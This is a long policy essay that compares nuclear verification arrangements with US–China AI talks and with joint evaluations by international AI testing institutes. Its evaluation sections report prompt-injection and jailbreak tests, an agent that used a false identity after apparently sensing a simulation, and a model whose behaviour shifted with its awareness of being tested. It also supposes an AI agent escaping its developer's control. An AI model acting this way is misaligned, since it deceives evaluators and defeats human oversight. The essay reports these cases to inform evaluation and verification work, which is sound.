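By the late 1980s Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium in plants that no international inspector visited. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's plants. In July 1991 the two governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

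ABACC borrows most of its inspectors from the nuclear organisations of Brazil and Argentina, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They are good at it partly because their regular jobs have taught them what such a plant should look like.

Other governments could reasonably worry that two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's nuclear weapons. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and their joint inspection agency, ABACC, therefore signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took effect in March 1994. The IAEA and ABACC coordinate their visits and share some cameras and seals, but each draws its own conclusions. The two countries thus began with a bilateral agreement and, within three years, linked it to a multilateral system while keeping it in force.

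The arrangement has also withstood a dispute over secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying the design was a commercial secret. Under a compromise, Brazil kept the machines behind screens, and the inspectors checked the pipes around them and measured the uranium going in and coming out.

Expecting the same from enemies would be a mistake. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1852, and in 1979 they had settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Neither had a finished nuclear weapon to hide. ABACC probably made relations more secure between two countries that were already friendly.

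### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. They work in four steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what it receives, uses and ships, and the government reports them to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors visit to count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.
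4. The IAEA compares what it found with the accounts.

Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for by adding receipts to the opening stock, then subtracting shipments and the closing stock they measure. If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg, it should have 380 kg left. If inspectors find 371 kg, 9 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

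Plutonium is harder to account for at large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without anyone being sure it was missing, so inspectors don't rely on accounts alone.

Accounting also can't find material that a government never declared. Inspectors had found nothing seriously wrong with Iraq's declared material, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and swab for traces of nuclear work. Governments choose whether to sign it, and Argentina and Brazil haven't.

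The NPT doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections. The United States and China are both in this group, though each has voluntarily opened some civil plants to inspectors. The IAEA's record therefore shows how to inspect countries that have given up a weapon, which is not the position of the two leading AI countries.

### Confirming a secret without seeing it

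After the Cold War, the United States and Russia faced a problem closer to the one with AI models. Both had plutonium from dismantled warheads and wanted to show that they would not turn it back into weapons. But the shape and exact composition of the pieces were secret, and the NPT forbids nuclear powers from helping others build a bomb. In 1996 the two countries began the Trilateral Initiative with the IAEA to find a way for inspectors to check the plutonium without learning those secrets.

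Their answer was a measuring system that hides its readings from the inspector. The plutonium stays in a closed container. Detectors measure its radiation, and a computer in a shielded box compares the readings with limits that everyone has agreed on. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each of a few questions, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain amount. Engineers call the shielding and the restricted display an information barrier.

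Each side then had to trust the box. The owner of the plutonium feared that it hid a transmitter, and the inspector feared that it would always show green. They could reduce both risks by examining the design together, building several identical copies, and letting the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. They could also test the box on plutonium that wasn't secret, including samples that should fail.

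By 2002 the participants had working prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but they ended the project, and neither government ever put its plutonium under the system. Solving the technical problem had proved easier than persuading either government to let inspectors in once relations stopped improving.

### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials first met about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but agreed on no action. Teams from the two countries discussed AI again in September 2026, during consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed that the two governments alert each other to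 AI incidents that threaten national security.

After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they don't quite match.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
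| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The White House text did not define an incident, which matters more than the two governments' disagreement over the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

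Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Leaders could use the hotline for any message, so they didn't have to define an emergency. A promise to warn the other side does need a definition, because a government can keep the promise only if it knows when the promise applies.

Nuclear agreements have dealt with this by specifying what countries should tell each other and when. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and landing area. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that lists what a country's warning should contain after an accident likely to spread dangerous radiation across a border. China and the United States both belong to it.

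An AI channel could start with cases in which silence would be dangerous for both governments. Someone might steal a model that is good at hacking, or an AI agent might escape its developer's control and start using computers in the other country. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it, and would need some reason to believe the message.

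The two governments want different things from the dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would continue the exchanges but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The US seems to see bilateral talks as a substitute for a multilateral system, while China seems to see them as an addition to one.

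### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also spoke of preventing a misunderstanding between the two systems. This is the closest the two governments have come to cooperating on evaluation, but it is still only an expectation, and it concerns methods. Bessent did not offer China any test results or access to a model.

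Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen nine days later. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese account called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The newspaper said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of incidents, which is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. The reported results did not include an exchange of testing practices.

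Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When the reporters asked what "minimal" meant, he said the two leaders hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

Bessent made the main addition the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own and that humans should always be involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). His version goes considerably further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included this broader commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control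 of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This seems hard to do, because a satellite can show that a missile has left its launcher, but not whether an officer thought about the decision for an hour or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds. An officer could defeat the agreement's purpose without breaching its wording by always approving what the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

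By the end of the month, the two sides had confirmed a further round for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither side appears to have published an account of that round by early December. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next address what developers have to do before they release a system. That would move it from testing methods to obligations, which the American government has avoided imposing even at home.

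Having trade officials lead the talks may also be a problem. Trade negotiators also signed the 1998 agreement on drug factories, which the FDA then took almost two decades to carry out. Bessent and He can agree to exchange testing practices, but evaluators would have to decide which ones they are willing to reveal. China doesn't belong to the network of AI institutes, so many of the people involved have probably never worked together.

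Military talks between the two countries suggest that the details could take a long time to work out. Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing revealed after the September summit was still unfinished. Progress had been slow partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). AI incidents may also be harder to observe than collisions between ships.

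Trump and Xi expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December (Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*).

### What rivals could check without exposing a model

Neither government will hand over the weights of its best closed models, and neither wants to teach the other how to get dangerous answers out of one, but there are still some things they could check.

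| What they check | What each side learns | What stays secret | How a partner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testing methods | How the other designs and reports its tests | Models, results, dangerous questions | Leave out its best methods |
| The same open-weight model, tested by both | Whether their tests agree | Closed models, and any questions they keep private | Hold back its strongest attacks |
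| A fingerprint of a model's file | Whether two copies are identical | The weights | Supply the fingerprint of another model |
| A closed model, tested in a sealed computer | A score | The weights and the questions | Put in a tamer model, or rig the computer |
| Chips in large data centres | Roughly how much training is possible | The models | Use chips it hasn't declared |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single weight, the fingerprint changes too, and nobody can work out the weights from it. A matching fingerprint could show that the model a company sells is the one that evaluators tested. But a harmless update changes the fingerprint as much as a dangerous one.

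The sealed computer would work like the Trilateral Initiative's box. China could supply encrypted questions and the United States an encrypted model, and the computer would release only a score. The model's owner could still substitute a less dangerous model, much as a weapons owner could put the wrong plutonium in the container. Each side would also have to trust the chips inside the computer, and neither is likely to trust chips that the other designed.

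The bigger difficulty is that a good evaluation takes more than one measurement. Plutonium gives off the same radiation whoever inspects it, but a model's score depends on how much effort the evaluators put into elicitation. They would lose most of what they need if the box hid the transcripts, but showing the transcripts may reveal the dangerous content that the box was meant to protect. The method would therefore suit narrow, fixed tests much better than a search for unknown abilities.

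### Why nobody can count models like plutonium

The IAEA's accounting can detect stolen plutonium because taking 9 kg from a plant leaves the plant with 9 kg less. Someone who steals an AI model makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted the models before and after the theft would get the same number.

The copy is also easy to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. It gives off no radiation and leaves no traces for inspectors to swab from a laboratory wall. No government has worked out how much of a model is dangerous, as the IAEA did when it settled on 8 kg of plutonium.

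Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. But the same chips can train a hacking model or run a film recommendation system, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Counting a country's chips would give a rough upper limit on what it could train, but that limit would become less useful every year.

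The trade dispute would also complicate a chip declaration. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. If China declared all its chips truthfully, Washington might learn which ones had got past its export controls. China would be foolish to make the declaration without some promise about how the Americans would use it.

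The country that is behind may also not want any limits. China has over 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* concludes that Beijing has considerably less incentive to restrict its arsenal. In AI, Bessent has said that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could easily suspect that checks on the most advanced models are meant to preserve that lead.

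Testing the same open-weight models would avoid most of these problems and come closest to the 1988 experiment. Each government could choose one model from its own country, and both could run their tests on both models and compare the scores. They would have to leave out subjects such as designing viruses, where the test itself is dangerous, and start with a less dangerous one, perhaps whether a model helps with ordinary fraud. The comparison with 1988 is imperfect because a closed model that a company is still testing in its own laboratory sends out no signal that the other country could measure. Once the Americans had corrected their formula, they could use it on every later Soviet explosion, because the signal reached them through the ground.

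## Do two institutes testing the same AI model get the same result?

If the United States and China tested the same open-weight model and got different scores, each might suspect the other of hiding something, even though a software setting could have caused the difference. Such differences are also a problem for governments that trust each other and want to use each other's results.

The network of AI institutes has examined this question in three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts no other joint exercises among the network's published work. The United States helped lead the 2024 pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. The list for the July 2025 exercise appears in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

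| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | Responses to harmful requests | Agents: data leaks and fraud, hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 for leaks and fraud |
| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Leaks and fraud: Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea. Hacking: Britain, the EU, Australia |

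### Three institutes and one maths test

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

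The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the difference in their maths scores mainly to how they had run the test. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit partway through a calculation gets no credit, even if it was about to reach the right answer. After the engineers fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent.

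For a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the institutes deliberately wrote their own instructions.

| Score (%) | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The American institute asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples. None of these scores is wrong. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user would. But if the American and British institutes had tested different models and published only these scores, a reader would have thought the American institute's model was much better.

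### The same requests in ten languages

For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models would respond acceptably to jailbreaks and to requests involving crime, privacy and copyright. Native speakers and another AI model each graded the responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model responded acceptably 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks.

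Some of the variation came from the translations. The Telugu team worked from English versions of prompts first written in Japanese, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English.

The law also differs between countries. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian evaluators pointed out that his copyright expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. A British and a Canadian evaluator could therefore both be right in grading the same response differently.

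Even where the law is the same, people disagree about how much detail is dangerous. When a model described ways to disable copyright protection, the English-language evaluator thought the answer too vague to help a criminal, but the French evaluator failed a very similar answer. In over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and another language, however, the model's answers differed in substance.

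The automatic grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses, 15 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. These averages overstate its reliability, because most responses were harmless and easy to grade. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, the grader agreed with humans about what was acceptable 90 per cent of the time, but it caught only 41 of the 81 responses they found unacceptable. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30 unacceptable responses.

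Some of the automatic grader's mistakes were obvious. In one case, a French prompt told a model to keep the password "Delta012" secret and then asked for the password. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The grader marked the secret as kept, even though the reply contained the password.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, a rate of 9.3 per cent. Software translated the prompts and graded the answers, so that rate could easily be too low or too high, but errors in those steps probably do not explain the whole gap.

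### Agents, settings and a misnamed file

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, and its scores were harder to interpret. To test for data leaks and fraud, the institutes gave two models the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A model passed if it handled the task safely, for example by refusing to steal someone's identity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 and 23 per cent.

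Two automatic graders disagreed with the human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the automatic graders classified the request as harmless.

The Canadian team noticed that one agent looked safer in Farsi than in English on some tasks. In those tasks, a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The team suspected that the agents were worse at following such instructions in Farsi, since their attempts to use tools failed more often. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An institute that reported only the pass rate could therefore count an agent's failed attempt to follow a malicious instruction as safe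 behavior.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, using software the US institute had written for one of the two sets of tasks. They changed one setting at a time and found that most had little effect on the scores. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one of the two models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one set of tasks fell by about 39 per cent, while Model F's score hardly changed. The list of key findings at the end of the same report wrongly identifies Model F as the sensitive one. UK AISI repeats the error in its summary, so a foreign regulator who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

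Results also varied by chance from one attempt to the next. Each model tried every hacking task ten times. On the easier set of 79 tasks, Model F solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and Model E was inconsistent in the same way on 39. An institute that tried each task only once could therefore get a noticeably different list of what a model can do. The testers found that five attempts removed most of the uncertainty caused by this variation, and that another five reduced it only a little further. The language tests in February and July had relied on a single run.

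Faults in the test setup caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. An automatic search found signs of problems with the test computer in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but their scores probably understate their ability.

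### Who checked whom

Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes always ran the models in these exercises, so the exercises compared whole institutes less often than the word "joint" suggests. In February 2025, for instance, most members graded responses that Singapore had produced. This shows whether Kenyan and French graders apply the same criteria, but not whether Kenya and France would have got the same responses from the model. The pilot is still the best evidence on that question, but it covered only three institutes and two easy tests.

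Kenya's role grew from grading responses to writing ten new fraud tasks. But there is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues say the reports may have left it out, or the two countries may have preferred other work. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the testing. Otherwise, a government could take part in an exercise for months and still be unable to check the result itself.

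### What the network has agreed on

In San Diego in December 2025, members agreed on eight points about good evaluation. The points include the steps described earlier, from setting a clear objective to reporting each evaluation separately. Members also agreed that evaluators should make tests realistic, explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them, and consider different languages and cultures.

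NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls this advice a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, though few scientists would dispute it.

According to the AI Security Institute, members couldn't agree on how much freedom evaluators should have to change a standard report template. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, and what to test first when money is short. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that three members have since published to some of the open questions. France suggests starting with the decision the test is meant to inform, and running a quick test before an expensive one. Canada wants evaluators to publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous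 datasets and details of jailbreaks. Singapore wrote about how to test whole AI systems.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. It addresses several of the problems from the earlier exercises. It recommends that evaluators always grade outputs by the same criteria, but allows them to use different prompts for different models if they want to measure each model's best performance. It also recommends that they compare a sample of automatic grades with human ones, run each question several times, and report how uncertain the result is.

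They should also use separate questions for refining prompts and for the final score. Otherwise a prompt may work well only on the questions used to refine it. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions go towards refining and the rest towards the final score.

The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it excludes agents, safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It therefore wouldn't cover most of what the British and American institutes tested together in 2024. Members plan to work on agents next, which makes sense given how often the graders disagreed about them.

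### How other laboratories prove themselves

A city that wants to know how much lead is in its drinking water will probably send samples to a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. To be accredited, a laboratory must show independent assessors that its staff are competent and impartial, that it has calibrated its equipment and validated its methods, and that it can estimate the uncertainty of its results. The accreditation covers only the tests it names, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure it in paint.

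Laboratory accreditation, like the FDA's assessments of European drug inspectors, can't show that a particular answer is right.

Accredited laboratories therefore also take part in proficiency tests where suitable ones exist. An organiser sends them all identical water samples, usually after establishing how much lead the water contains. Each laboratory reports its result without knowing the others'. The organiser then tells each one how far off it was, and any laboratory that did badly has to find out why.

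AI institutes could copy much of this by testing the same open-weight model on the same tasks and comparing scores only after everyone has finished. The pilot came close, but its experts met every week to coordinate. That was sensible for a first attempt, but a proficiency test should show how an institute performs on its own.

### How far apart is too far

Two careful laboratories will rarely report exactly the same number, so organisers need a way to decide whether a difference matters. One common measure is the *E*ₙ number, which divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

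E_n = |x_A − x_B| / √(U_A² + U_B²)

Here x_A and x_B are the two results, and U_A and U_B are their expanded uncertainties, usually two standard errors each. If E_n is 1 or less, the results are compatible.

Suppose institute A finds that a model solves 84 of 200 tasks (42 per cent) and institute B that it solves 102 of 200 (51 per cent). The standard error of a proportion x measured on n tasks is √(x(1 − x)/n).

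- For A, it is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.035, so U_A ≈ 0.070.
- For B, it is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 200) ≈ 0.035, so U_B ≈ 0.071.
- The combined uncertainty is √(0.070² + 0.071²) ≈ 0.099.
- E_n ≈ 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91.

The results are compatible despite the difference of nine percentage points. If each institute had used 800 tasks and got the same percentages, the uncertainties would be half as large, E_n would be about 1.81, and the institutes would have to look for a cause.

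By this calculation, institutes that ran 200 tasks each could miss a real difference of almost ten points. If they followed the network's rule of thumb and kept only 50 of those tasks for the final score, they could miss a difference of almost 20 points. Keeping the final tasks separate makes the score fairer but much less precise, unless the institutes write more tasks. An institute could also look reliable by testing very little, because its uncertainty would be so large that almost any result would count as compatible.

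The formula also assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. This is false if both institutes use the same 200 tasks, because they share any luck in the choice of tasks. They should then compare the results task by task. Suppose B solved all 84 tasks that A solved, plus 18 more. If the two institutes were equally good at getting results out of the model, the chance that all 18 disagreements would go the same way is about 1 in 131,000. The results are clearly different, even though E_n is still 0.91.

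The network didn't define the ± figures on the pilot's maths scores, but they match one standard error for the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test. If they are standard errors, the British and American scores after debugging give an E_n of about 1.02, just over the limit of 1. Both institutes used the same questions, so the real disagreement was probably clearer than this figure suggests. For the reading test, E_n is about 9.4, which is unsurprising because the institutes deliberately chose different instructions.

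The ± figures also leave out most of the error. Before debugging, Singapore's software made its maths score more than six points too low, while the standard errors were about half a point. A chemist would try to account for every known source of error in the uncertainty, including the equipment and the person using it. AI institutes could estimate their uncertainty by running the same test with several reasonable prompts and graders and reporting how much the score changes.

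### When both institutes are wrong

Two institutes can get the same result and both be wrong. If both had run the hacking task with the misnamed file, they would have understated the model's ability in the same way, and E_n would have been close to zero.

Laboratories can agree on a result that is misleading, as car regulators learned from Volkswagen. The company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, so any competent laboratory would have got the same clean result. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road.

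An AI model can recognise a test from clues in the text it reads, without being programmed to do so. In the July 2025 exercise, agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation in at least seven of the English cases. Seah and colleagues describe one agent that invented a false identity and applied for a US social security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It isn't clear whether that agent would have refused if the application had looked real.

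Later evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. When Anthropic ran an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model wrote in about 13 per cent of the transcripts that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In its guidance, the network advises evaluators to report such remarks and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

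A model's training data may also include a public test's questions, so the British institute kept most of its hacking tasks private. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US institute. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Two institutes that want to keep their questions secret could still share a small sample to check each other's methods, though those questions would be less useful afterwards.

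A water laboratory can check its result against a sample with a known amount of lead, but AI institutes usually have no right answer to compare theirs with. One institute could create a known answer by training an open-weight model to hide a particular ability and asking a partner to find it. If the partner failed, the institutes would learn more than from another pair of matching scores.

### How long a result lasts

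Even a correct result can go out of date when the developer updates the model. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 in March and June 2023 whether certain numbers were prime. Its accuracy on the same questions fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the newer version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to.

A model's safety can change just as quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. If an institute had finished its tests on 24 April, its report would have been accurate for the earlier version, which most people stopped using the next day and got back the following week.

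Even without an update, the same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. Some companies compress the weights to save money or limit how much text the model can read at once. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the exact version of the model, the company running it, the settings and the version of the test code. An institute that received this record could at least check whether it was testing the same model in the same setup. With an open-weight model it could also rerun the test years later, but a developer may withdraw a closed model at any time.

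The network's work has also become outdated. The network presented the language exercise in Paris in February 2025 and published the full evaluation report in June. By then, Google had replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3.

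## Do agreements survive political conflict?

Two institutes can compare results only while both have access to the model. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and in September it reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until its own officials had reviewed them. Britain had a memorandum on AI testing with the United States throughout, but it did not protect British access. Political disputes have also strained the much stronger agreements that governments have on aircraft and medical devices.

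### The June block on foreign users

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the department sent the directive. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as the University of Surrey explains, it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

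The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This is only Anthropic's side, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

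British testers had already done their main work on Mythos and Fable. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But the wording of the order made no exception for foreign testers, so it would have stopped them from checking the models again.

The government first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced that request to two White House offices, including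 the Office of the National Cyber Director, but relied on a single unnamed source. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the order to Anthropic came only ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government. A foreign institute therefore had to deal with both a voluntary system and a binding export power, without knowing which one officials would use next.

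### The autumn interruption

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let the UK's AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

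eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the newspaper's account relied on people familiar with the matter. AISI's director then acknowledged the lack of access in his letter to a parliamentary committee, so that part no longer depends on unnamed sources. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic's motive is less certain. The company said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, but it didn't say whether officials had told it to exclude the British.

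The institute had tested an earlier preview of Mythos in April. That model was the first to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Without access to Mythos 5.1, British officials couldn't find out before its release whether it succeeded more often. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but didn't have Mythos 5.1 either.

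On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Three anonymous sources, including officials from both governments, are decent evidence that the request was made, but nobody has published its text. It isn't clear whether it covered the models that both companies had launched on 22 September, or how long a US review would take.

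The senior official said that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have reviewed Astra first, which would fit the official's statement. If they did not, the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

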